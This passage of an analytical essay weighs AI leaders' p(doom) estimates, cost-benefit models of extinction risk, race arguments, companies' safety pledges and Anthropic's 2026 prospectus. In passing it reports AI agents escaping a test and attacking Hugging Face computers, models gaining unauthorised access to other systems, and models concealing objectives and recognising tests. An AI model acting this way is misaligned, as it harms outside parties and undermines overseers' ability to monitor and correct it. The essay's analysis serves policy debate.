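Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI is correct. Examples are research on AI risks, early warning systems, compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Someone with a p(doom) of 0.01% and someone with a p(doom) of 50% could both support all of these. But Narayanan and Kapoor also cautiously recommend promoting competition and the release of open models, which they admit could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. That policy is a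 good idea only if superintelligence is sufficiently unlikely, so it depends on the kind of estimate they want to avoid.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects superintelligence soon, disputes the idea of setting some risks aside as speculative. The asteroid example seems to support the group, since astronomers kept measuring until they knew the true risk, even though the 2% might have turned out to be zero.

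In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor again favoured resilience, meaning many smaller measures that help society cope with harm, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Stephen Downes, a writer on education and technology who disagrees with them, summarised their three objections to extraordinary intervention: it restricts people because of anticipated rather than demonstrated harms, limits the liberty of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal government. The first objection is hard to apply to extinction, which nobody can demonstrate in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor had conceded in 2024 that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late.

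### Belief and Plausibility

Asking for a single number may cause some of the trouble. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes asking for three numbers and explains the idea with a die.

You have seen three of a die's six faces. One has a star and two are blank. Only one star is certain, so the evidence supports a 1/6 chance of rolling a star. Lohn calls this Belief, the strength of the evidence in favour of something. The three unseen faces might all have stars too, so the chance could be as high as 4/6. He calls this Plausibility, which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against. If you had to name a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three faces you have seen has a star. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the faces you haven't seen.

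Lohn writes such a state of knowledge as a triplet, [*C*, *N*, *I*]. *C* is certainty that the event will happen, *N* is certainty that it won't, and *I* is ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief is *C*, Plausibility is 1 − *N*, and the probability is

*p* = *C* / (*C* + *N*).

This formula does not account for ignorance, so people who know very different amounts can state the same probability. Lohn illustrates this with the 25% that the concerned group gave in the 2023 forecasting study.

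| Case | Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The die | [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| An expert with no ignorance | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| An expert with almost total ignorance | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

The expert with no ignorance has strong evidence against a catastrophe and some evidence for one, while the other has almost no evidence either way. A legislator might prepare for a known danger in the first case and pay for research in the second, but if she asks both experts for their p(doom), both will say 25%. Lohn adds that some people may say "25% probability" when they mean 25% Belief. If such a person has no evidence against catastrophe, the triplet is [0.25, 0, 0.75], and the formula would give a probability of 100%.

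The method could also help locate disagreements. In the 2023 study, the sceptics gave 0.1% and the concerned group gave 25%, yet both groups could have had the same Belief. Lohn's example is [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] for the sceptics and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] for the concerned group, where the first number is Belief. In that case, they would agree on how strong the evidence for catastrophe is and should spend their time discussing the evidence against it.

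Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for the probability, but also to ask how certain the forecaster is that the event will occur (or how strong the evidence for it is) and how certain they are that it will not occur (or how strong the evidence against it is). Answers to both questions would make Amodei's 25% much more useful.

Lohn admits that the new numbers are as much an attempt to "quantify the unknowable" as the old ones, and that experts have had less practice giving them. Combining experts' answers is also awkward. Suppose two experts with independent evidence are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's answer represents ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%. If it represents certainty that no catastrophe will occur, one standard rule gives 4.2% and another gives 3%. He says that no rule is always best and that some lead to paradoxes.

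When ignorance is nearly total, tiny changes in the triplet can also change the probability greatly. If the expert who gave [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] moves a thousandth from ignorance to certainty of catastrophe, the probability rises from 25% to 40%. Probably no one can judge evidence that finely. A legislator also can't use the method to decide how to act when Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%. Lohn expects that such high Plausibility could lead to more aggressive policy, though someone who looked only at Belief might do nothing.

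### When the number changes the decision

Narayanan and Kapoor compare some arguments about extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely he is to exist. If the loss of all future generations counts as almost infinitely bad, any probability above zero justifies any sacrifice. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley agree that democratic governments can't use an argument that would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today. But they argue that governments don't need it, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

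In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value a life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Jones then built a model with a one-off extinction risk of between 0% and 2%, and ran it ten million times with different assumptions. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, although it was zero in a third of the runs. He concluded that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases, even if future generations count for nothing.

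His basic argument is sound, but the model's figures look too high. In his main case, the country spends 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or about $134,000 a person, and the risk falls from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000 a person. The model seems to count the benefit of ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption. If it counted all ten years, even the first dollar spent in his main case would return less than a dollar, so his conclusion would hold only if safety spending worked better than he assumes. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, noted the huge uncertainty about the model's inputs but urged economists not to abandon important problems for lack of data.

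A simpler calculation shows when the choice between 0.4%, roughly the median superforecaster's figure, and 10% matters. Suppose that within ten years AI either kills everyone or kills no one, that a life is worth $10 million, and that only Americans now alive count. Suppose also that GDP per head stays at $85,000, that money and lives count equally whenever they are lost, and that the policy doesn't delay any of AI's benefits. If *p* is the risk without the policy and *f* is the share of the risk that the policy removes, the policy is worth having when

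*f* × *p* × $10 million > cost per person.

The table applies this to two invented policies. The first is a modest system of testing and incident reports, and the second is a research programme that costs 1% of GDP a year.

| Policy | Cost per person over ten years | Share of risk removed | Benefit if the risk is 0.4% | Benefit if the risk is 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing and incident reports | $100 | 1% | $400 | $10,000 |
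| Research programme | $8,500 | 10% | $4,000 | $100,000 |

Testing is worth its cost at both 10% and 0.4%, so a legislator can vote for it without deciding whom to believe. The research programme breaks even at 0.85%, so it is worth its cost only at the higher probability. Replacing 10% with Amodei's 25% would change neither decision. For policies like these, the differences among worried AI leaders matter much less than the gap between them and the superforecasters.

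The share of risk removed matters as much as the probability. If the research programme removed half the risk instead of a tenth, it would be worth $20,000 a person even at 0.4%, and the legislator could vote for it too. Nobody has a good estimate of that share, and p(doom) doesn't include one. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that even "doing nothing" about the risk is hard to define, because companies already try to make their AI controllable so they can sell it.

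### How much risk to accept for faster growth

A government might also have to decide whether to allow transformative AI at all, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculated the greatest one-off risk of immediate extinction that a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth. In their model, the economy grows 1.75% a year without such AI, and the planner discounts future well-being by 3% a year.

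The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. In Growiec and Prettner's preferred case, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption rises. Even if AI raised growth to 30% a year, the planner would accept a risk of no more than 0.28%, so both 0.4% and 10% would be too high. If each doubling of consumption instead adds the same amount to well-being, the limit for 30% growth is 45%, and the planner would go ahead at either figure. Under the same assumption, the choice between the two figures matters if AI raises growth only to 5%, because the limit is then 8.7% and the planner would accept a risk of 0.4% but refuse one of 10%.

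With 30% growth, the assumption about the value of wealth changes the acceptable risk by a factor of about 160, while 0.4% and 10% differ by a factor of only 25. Two legislators who agreed on p(doom) could still disagree about whether to permit the technology, and no forecaster could resolve their disagreement. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes a similar result from an earlier model by Jones, in which explosive growth outweighs the extinction risk only if extra wealth keeps much of its value or AI greatly lengthens lives.

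Growiec and Prettner also asked what the planner would pay to remove the risk if nobody could stop the technology. Even under the assumptions most favourable to taking risks in that comparison, with 30% growth and each doubling of consumption worth the same, the planner would give up as much as 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because an economy growing that fast would make up the loss in about seven years. But the estimate assumes that the payment would remove the whole risk, which nobody knows how to do.

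Growiec and Prettner doubt that a benevolent planner will make the decision. They expect a few political leaders and heads of AI laboratories to make it, and they think these people's careers suggest an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk.

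## Whether AI leaders act as their numbers imply

When the head of an AI company gives a 25% chance of disaster, the obvious response, as Axios put it in September 2026, is "Then why are you racing to build it?" The charge is that an executive who keeps building AI either doesn't believe his own number or doesn't care about it, since an engineer who thought a bridge had a one in four chance of collapsing wouldn't open it to traffic. A legislator would want to know which, because a number the executive doesn't believe is useless as testimony, and if he believes it and doesn't care, his company needs more supervision than most.

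One answer is that the benefits justify the risk. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father had died of a disease a few years before there was a cure. This answer needs strong assumptions if the risk is 10% to 25%. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a planner would accept such a risk only if AI made growth much faster and extra wealth kept much of its value as people grew richer.

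The more common answer is that somebody else would build the technology anyway, and less safely. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent making a version of this argument about countries: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

### When joining a race makes it safer

Suppose, hypothetically, that AI has a 20% chance of destroying civilisation if a careless company leads the race and a 15% chance if a careful one does. If a careless company would otherwise lead, a careful researcher can reduce the risk by starting her own company and taking the lead. She can then sincerely tell a journalist that the risk is 15% and continue working on AI.

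But her company also gives the others someone to outrun. If its arrival makes everyone hurry, and the hurry adds six percentage points whoever leads, the risk is 26% with the careless company in front and 21% with hers. Even if she wins, the world is in more danger than if she had stayed at home. She may also lose. Let *q* be her chance of leading and *d* the number of points that her entry adds. The risk after she joins is

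*q*(15 + *d*) + (1 − *q*)(20 + *d*) = 20 + *d* − 5*q*,

which is below 20 only if *d* < 5*q*. With an even chance of leading, she makes things safer only if her entry adds less than 2.5 points.

Amodei claims that Anthropic brings a further benefit, which he calls the race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Once a few have done this, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. If copying makes the careless company *r* points safer, the condition becomes *d* < 5*q* + *r*(1 − *q*). With an even chance of leading and *r* at 3, the condition lets the researcher add almost 4 points instead of 2.5.

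Amodei also concedes that, although the race to the top works best for the company in front, "being ahead also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic is drawing others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top. He thinks that is a poor trade because he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place.

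Outsiders can check some of this. Rivals would clearly carry on today if any one company dropped out, though that was less certain in 2021, when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. Inspectors with enough access could judge whether one company is more careful than another. A journalist could test the recruiting claim by asking the companies that lost the recruits. It is much harder to find out how far Anthropic has sped up its competitors, because nobody can observe the race without Anthropic in it. Nobody can measure the 20% or the 15% at all.

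Any company can also make this argument. Altman told Musk in 2015 that someone other than Google should develop AI first, and six years later some of Altman's staff left to found Anthropic. If every company thinks it is the careful one, they will all start developing AI, most of them will be wrong about themselves, and each new company will add to the pressure to hurry. In Axios' *Scoop*, an interview the day after he resigned, Coxon said there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help people justify pushing ahead.

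Still, a leader can consistently hold a high p(doom) and work at an AI company, so the simplest charge of hypocrisy fails. But leaders who say they are building AI only because their rivals would do so anyway should be more careful than those rivals. They should also want enforceable rules that slow every company at once, including their own.

### What the companies have spent and promised

The companies describe their spending on safety mostly in words, although it should be the easiest thing to compare. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying AI's risks, addressing them and informing the public, which could mean a tenth or a half. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety in August. Roger Dearnaley, a reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares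 That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), wrote that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. Nobody can say how large these changes are without headcounts from before and after. For scale, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on the control of superintelligence. Less than a year later, both of the team's leaders had left and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Fortune reported at the time, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the promised computing power.

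The five companies most often compared (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta) all promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish the level of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep the risk below that level. Meta published its framework in February 2025. Musk's xAI issued a draft that month, missed its own May deadline for the final version, and released its Grok 4 model in July without the usual safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish the model's safety documentation until weeks later.

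Several of these promises now depend on what competitors do. Google said in its 2025 framework that it might not adopt its own protocols unless other companies adopted similar ones. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would help nobody while competitors pressed ahead. The new policy provides for a delay if Anthropic's leaders believe both that the company is ahead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

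Kaplan uses the race reply to justify being less careful. That undermines the original argument, which assumed that the careful company would stay careful after joining. In the model, every safeguard a company drops to keep up moves its 15% closer to its rival's 20%. If the two figures become equal, joining has sped up the race without reducing the risk. Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor but expected it to happen: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

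### What they have asked of lawmakers

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. So the two leaders who publicly give a double-digit probability, Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, did not oppose the bill, which is roughly what one would expect if they meant their numbers.

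OpenAI's record since then is harder to interpret. Days before Amodei's September essay, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, including independent assessment, and would continue to support state laws that strengthened AI safety (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, Associated Press). That same week Alex Bores, a New York legislator who works on AI regulation, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat compulsory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. Congress had passed no national rule, so defeating a state's audit requirement would have left that state without a compulsory audit, even if OpenAI sincerely preferred one national rule to fifty state ones.

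Anthropic has asked for regulation for longer and in more detail. In June 2026 Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared AI's encounter with politics to the hobbits' attempt to rouse Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Four months later, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill on the risks of advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put their agreement on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, a summary of reporting by Punchbowl. Anthropic wanted to make the bill stricter by requiring public disclosure of the risks from its systems. But it also objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions, and removing that power would have weakened the bill.

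The second objection fits poorly with a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe, since a regulator who can act quickly is most valuable when the danger is great and sudden. But Anthropic had reason to be wary of the executive branch, because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after a dispute over military use of its models. Either a frightened company or a self-interested one might have made this objection.

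On 16 October Politico published a bill that Anthropic itself had been circulating, and it disappointed many people who share the company's worries. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, The Next Web reported. It would have let the government block a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it. By 30 November Amodei was writing that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect companies from being sued. He also backed three bills meant to restrain China's access to advanced chips. Those bills fit the race reply well, because a longer lead over China would give American companies more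 time to slow down.

### The July letter and the September calls

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement prompted by the prospect of AI that automates AI research. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", because each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, accurately described the tools as something to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary.

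Reports give different numbers of signatories mainly because people kept signing. A copy of the list saved on the first day by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 names. The letter's page showed 1,171 on 29 July, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) gave 1,324 on 2 August. The signatories included Amodei, Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

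With that much support from leadership, signing can't have been very risky for most people. Yet 267 of the first 1,134 signed anonymously, so some employees apparently thought it might be risky for them. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed by name, went further than the letter and wrote that to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down the race."

The chief executives called for an actual slowdown six weeks later, on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. in Washington. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis said at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct and the details needed work. Musk had already signed the best-known earlier industry-wide call, an open letter of March 2023 that asked laboratories to pause their largest training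 runs for six months. Berkowitz mistakenly thought he had stayed out of such calls and so found his support in September startling. Musk had registered xAI in Nevada about two weeks before the 2023 letter came out.

Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and, without being told to, attacked computers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that a swarm that was more capable but no better behaved could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

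His plan had three steps. Each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly an employee's access. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

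Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown, writing that every laboratory already has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace, and can act on its own. His chief scientist had signed a call only for the means to slow down, so their positions don't quite contradict each other. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the companies they regulate.

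### Whether any company slowed down

OpenAI had already stopped some of its work by then, though in response to an accident. Heath described the pause after the Hugging Face attack as covering frontier training, while *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (Deutscher, 2026) described it more narrowly. On 23 October, a little over nine weeks after those reports, the company said it had resumed reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and internal use of its most advanced systems. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that the company had tightened security and cut off frontier training from the internet.

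Customers would hardly have noticed the pause, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during it and promoted the model as a "generational leap". During the pause OpenAI also revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of the Millennium Prize problems. Three days after the release, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer".

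Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. OpenAI could still raise money privately, so the decision was less of a sacrifice than it may seem. In October it was raising up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to CNBC reporting that Newsquawk relayed.

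Anthropic delayed training its next model without an accident forcing it to. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei's announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. In October, Mowshowitz had concluded from the company's prospectus that it would not slow its work unilaterally.

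If the company's lead over a rival is three months, the six-week delay uses up nearly half of it. The delay also offers little protection, even by Amodei's own standard. In September he wrote that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is about a ninth of a year. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, called the essay a step in the right direction in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), but argued that making the risk very small would take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal.

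Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word for the reason behind the delay. Companies don't publish their training schedules, so one that needed six more weeks for ordinary technical reasons could say it was being cautious. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic may be able to confirm its account, which is a good reason to have them.

| Company and leader | Leader's public probability | Coordinated slowdown, September 2026 | Delay to the company's own work |
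| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Amodei | 10–25% | Proposed it | Pretraining of the next model, at least six weeks |
| xAI, Musk | 10–20% | Backed it | Musk's endorsement promised none |
| OpenAI, Altman | No number | Backed it | Some frontier training, about nine weeks |
| Google DeepMind, Hassabis | Above zero | Backed its direction | Hassabis's endorsement promised none |
| Meta, Zuckerberg | No known number | Rejected it | Zuckerberg left the pace to each company |

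A leader's p(doom) is a poor guide to whether their company slowed down. Musk gives one of the highest figures but did not promise to slow down. The longest pause was at OpenAI, whose chief executive gives no figure. A model's escape seems to have affected a training schedule more than any leader's p(doom) has.

Amodei believes that people can build AI safely, and he has said that Anthropic would stop altogether "if we ever came to believe differently". Hubinger's post contains no such commitment. At 25% Amodei evidently still thinks safe AI is possible, but he hasn't said whether he would stop at 40% or at 90%.

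### What a sacrifice shows

Individuals can act more freely than companies, and a few have given something up. Hinton left Google in May 2023, at 75, so that he could talk about the dangers without considering how this affected the company. He told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself about his life's work with the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." He probably gave up little by leaving, since most people have retired by that age. He also said that Google had acted very responsibly.

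Coxon gave up more. Anthropic employees have to stay for six months before they own any of their shares. He left in September after four months, shortly before the company went public, and lost all of his. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. Other researchers, particularly at Google, had resigned over safety after years of work and presumably kept their shares.

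He did keep his shares in OpenAI, his former employer, so he could still profit if his warning was a way of advertising powerful AI. But he had accused both companies of irresponsibility and suggested a temporary ban on improving their models, which seems unlikely to raise the value of either. He also gained an audience, which some people would give up a lot of money for, though he could hardly have counted on it. His post had more than 115 million views by the time of the interview.

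A rough calculation shows how much the sacrifice should persuade a listener. Suppose half of the researchers who say they are frightened mean it, and 20 in 1,000 of the sincere ones would give up their shares and leave, compared with 1 in 1,000 of the insincere ones. Then 20 of every 21 who leave are sincere, so a listener who began with 50% confidence in Coxon's honesty should end with about 95%. These numbers are invented too, but any plausible ones would also raise the listener's confidence.

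Coxon's actions don't settle whether he is right about the danger. In October 1844, thousands of Americans who followed the preacher William Miller sincerely expected the Second Coming, and some left their crops to rot in the fields. People act on what they believe, so a frightened researcher would resign just as readily if AI were harmless but the evidence had misled him. A legislator has to look at the evidence itself to judge the danger. Coxon offered some when he said that models now know when they are being tested and reason about it, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Other researchers can check that claim without knowing anything about his shares.

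Staying doesn't show that the other colleagues are insincere either, because many of them accept the race reply and think they do more good inside. A legislator also can't infer a probability from a resignation. Someone who thought the risk was 5% might give up his shares as readily as someone who thought it was 50%, so even the most expensive act doesn't show whether a person's p(doom) is 10% or 25%.

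## What Anthropic told investors about extinction

On 26 October 2026, seven weeks after Coxon gave up his shares, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic had to describe the dangers of AI in it. Investors who buy shares under a misleading prospectus can sue the company for their losses, even if the mistake was an honest one, whereas Amodei risks little if he is careless with a percentage at a conference. The prospectus therefore shows how Anthropic describes the risk when its readers have money at stake and its lawyers have checked the wording.

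### Why companies warn too much

A risk factor is a passage in a prospectus about something that could make the investment lose money. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales in the US, requires companies to discuss the material ones. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Supreme Court said in 1988 that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its magnitude.

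By that test, even a small chance of extinction seems material. The offering valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, so a 10% chance of losing the whole company is an expected loss of $150 billion, and a 0.4% chance is $6 billion. But extinction would also wipe out every other investment, so the danger gives an investor no financial reason to prefer government bonds to Anthropic's shares. The State of AI, a website about the industry, said in September that a warning about extinction would be "either the most material risk factor ever filed or a category error".

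Companies have much more reason to warn too much than too little. Investors are unlikely to sue because a danger listed in the prospectus never came about, but leaving one out can be ruinous. According to Anthropic (2026), investors bought 1.127 billion shares in the offering at $83 each. If an AI accident cut the share price to $40, and a court found that the prospectus had hidden the danger, they could claim up to $43 a share, or about $48 billion. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies share offerings, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common.

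A frightening sentence in a prospectus protects the company that writes it, so it is weaker evidence than an admission against interest. But courts have held that a company can mislead investors by presenting something that has already happened as a mere possibility, so the tenses in a prospectus are informative. Anthropic wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could help people develop chemical or biological weapons, and that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reported that the company also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic described the danger to humanity only in terms of what AI "could" do.

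### The sentence about humanity

Risk factors fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), and run to about 69,800 words. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) printed the full 61-word sentence that attracted the most attention. In it, Anthropic writes that concerns "have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", as well as by regulators, policymakers and others in the industry. The concern is that, without appropriate safeguards, sufficiently advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse them, turn them into weapons or let them act with great autonomy.

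In the sentence, Anthropic reports "concerns" held by some people, including some of its own, but doesn't say whether the company shares them. The concerns are about "sufficiently advanced AI systems", which any company might build. ABC News made the warning stronger by summarising Anthropic as saying that "its products" could pose an existential risk. In September, Hubinger had written that "we really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone.

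| | Hubinger's post | Amodei in interviews | The sentence in the prospectus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who holds the belief | "We", and Hubinger personally | Amodei | People inside and outside Anthropic |
| Probability | Over 10% | 10–25% | None |
| Outcome | AI kills all humans | Usually a catastrophe for civilisation | "Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| Period | Ten years | None | None |
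| Condition | None stated | None stated | Appropriate safeguards are missing |

The condition about safeguards makes the sentence almost impossible to disprove, because a catastrophe would imply that the safeguards weren't appropriate. An investor would want to know how likely Anthropic is to have adequate ones in time. Hubinger's post was more helpful on that point, because he wrote that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Elsewhere in the prospectus, Anthropic concedes that its existing safeguards are "incomplete". According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company also wrote that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

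Mills and Ortutay both picked out the most alarming passages in the prospectus, but neither reported a probability of catastrophe in it. Nolan mentioned 10% to 25%, but as Amodei's own public estimate. Including a number would have been legally awkward. Under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, an honest opinion in this kind of filing isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for that opinion. Amodei gave his range in brief answers to interviewers, and lawyers would have struggled to document a basis for it.

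The missing number is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic's directors privately think the risk is smaller. Still, an investor who read all 335 pages would have learned less about the chief executive's estimate than someone who watched him on Bloomberg. Anthropic said more about how large the damage could be. Nolan quotes its warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might be able to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

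### Why readers found it both mild and extreme

Two days after the prospectus came out, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He complained that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated most alignment problems as prosaic. He thought the company wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible, and that it had also played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

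Mills, by contrast, called these "the wildest IPO risk factors in history" (an initial public offering is a company's first sale of shares to the public) and wrote that no other company in modern times had gone to such existential extremes.

Both descriptions are fair, because Mowshowitz was comparing the prospectus with what Anthropic's own people say about AI, while Mills was comparing it with other companies' filings. Mowshowitz's comparison is more useful for judging whether Anthropic describes the danger consistently. The length of the risk section, which much of the coverage emphasised, is weaker evidence of alarm. By Axios's count, the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words for its risk factors and Meta used 15,600, yet few people expect quantum computers to cause human extinction.

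The State of AI had predicted in September that Anthropic would present catastrophic risk as regulatory exposure, reputational harm and liability. That was mostly right. Anthropic wrote, for example, that its models might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, and that this could lead to accidents, government intervention and harm to its business. It also warned that a serious accident at any AI company could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation. The sentence about humanity is an exception, because it describes harm to everyone.

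The prospectus also presents faster AI development as a commercial necessity. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. In a post on the day the shares began trading, Max Tegmark accused AI leaders of warning about such self-improvement in public while pursuing it in private and boasting to investors that it was their "competitive advantage" (quoted in Direct Message News, *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”*, 2026).

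"In private" is wrong if he meant the prospectus, which anyone can read. But Anthropic does seem to have emphasized the danger more to the public and the commercial advantage more to investors. This is better evidence of tailoring than anything in Amodei's interviews, where his figures barely changed between audiences. Some of the difference arises because a prospectus has to explain how a company intends to make money.

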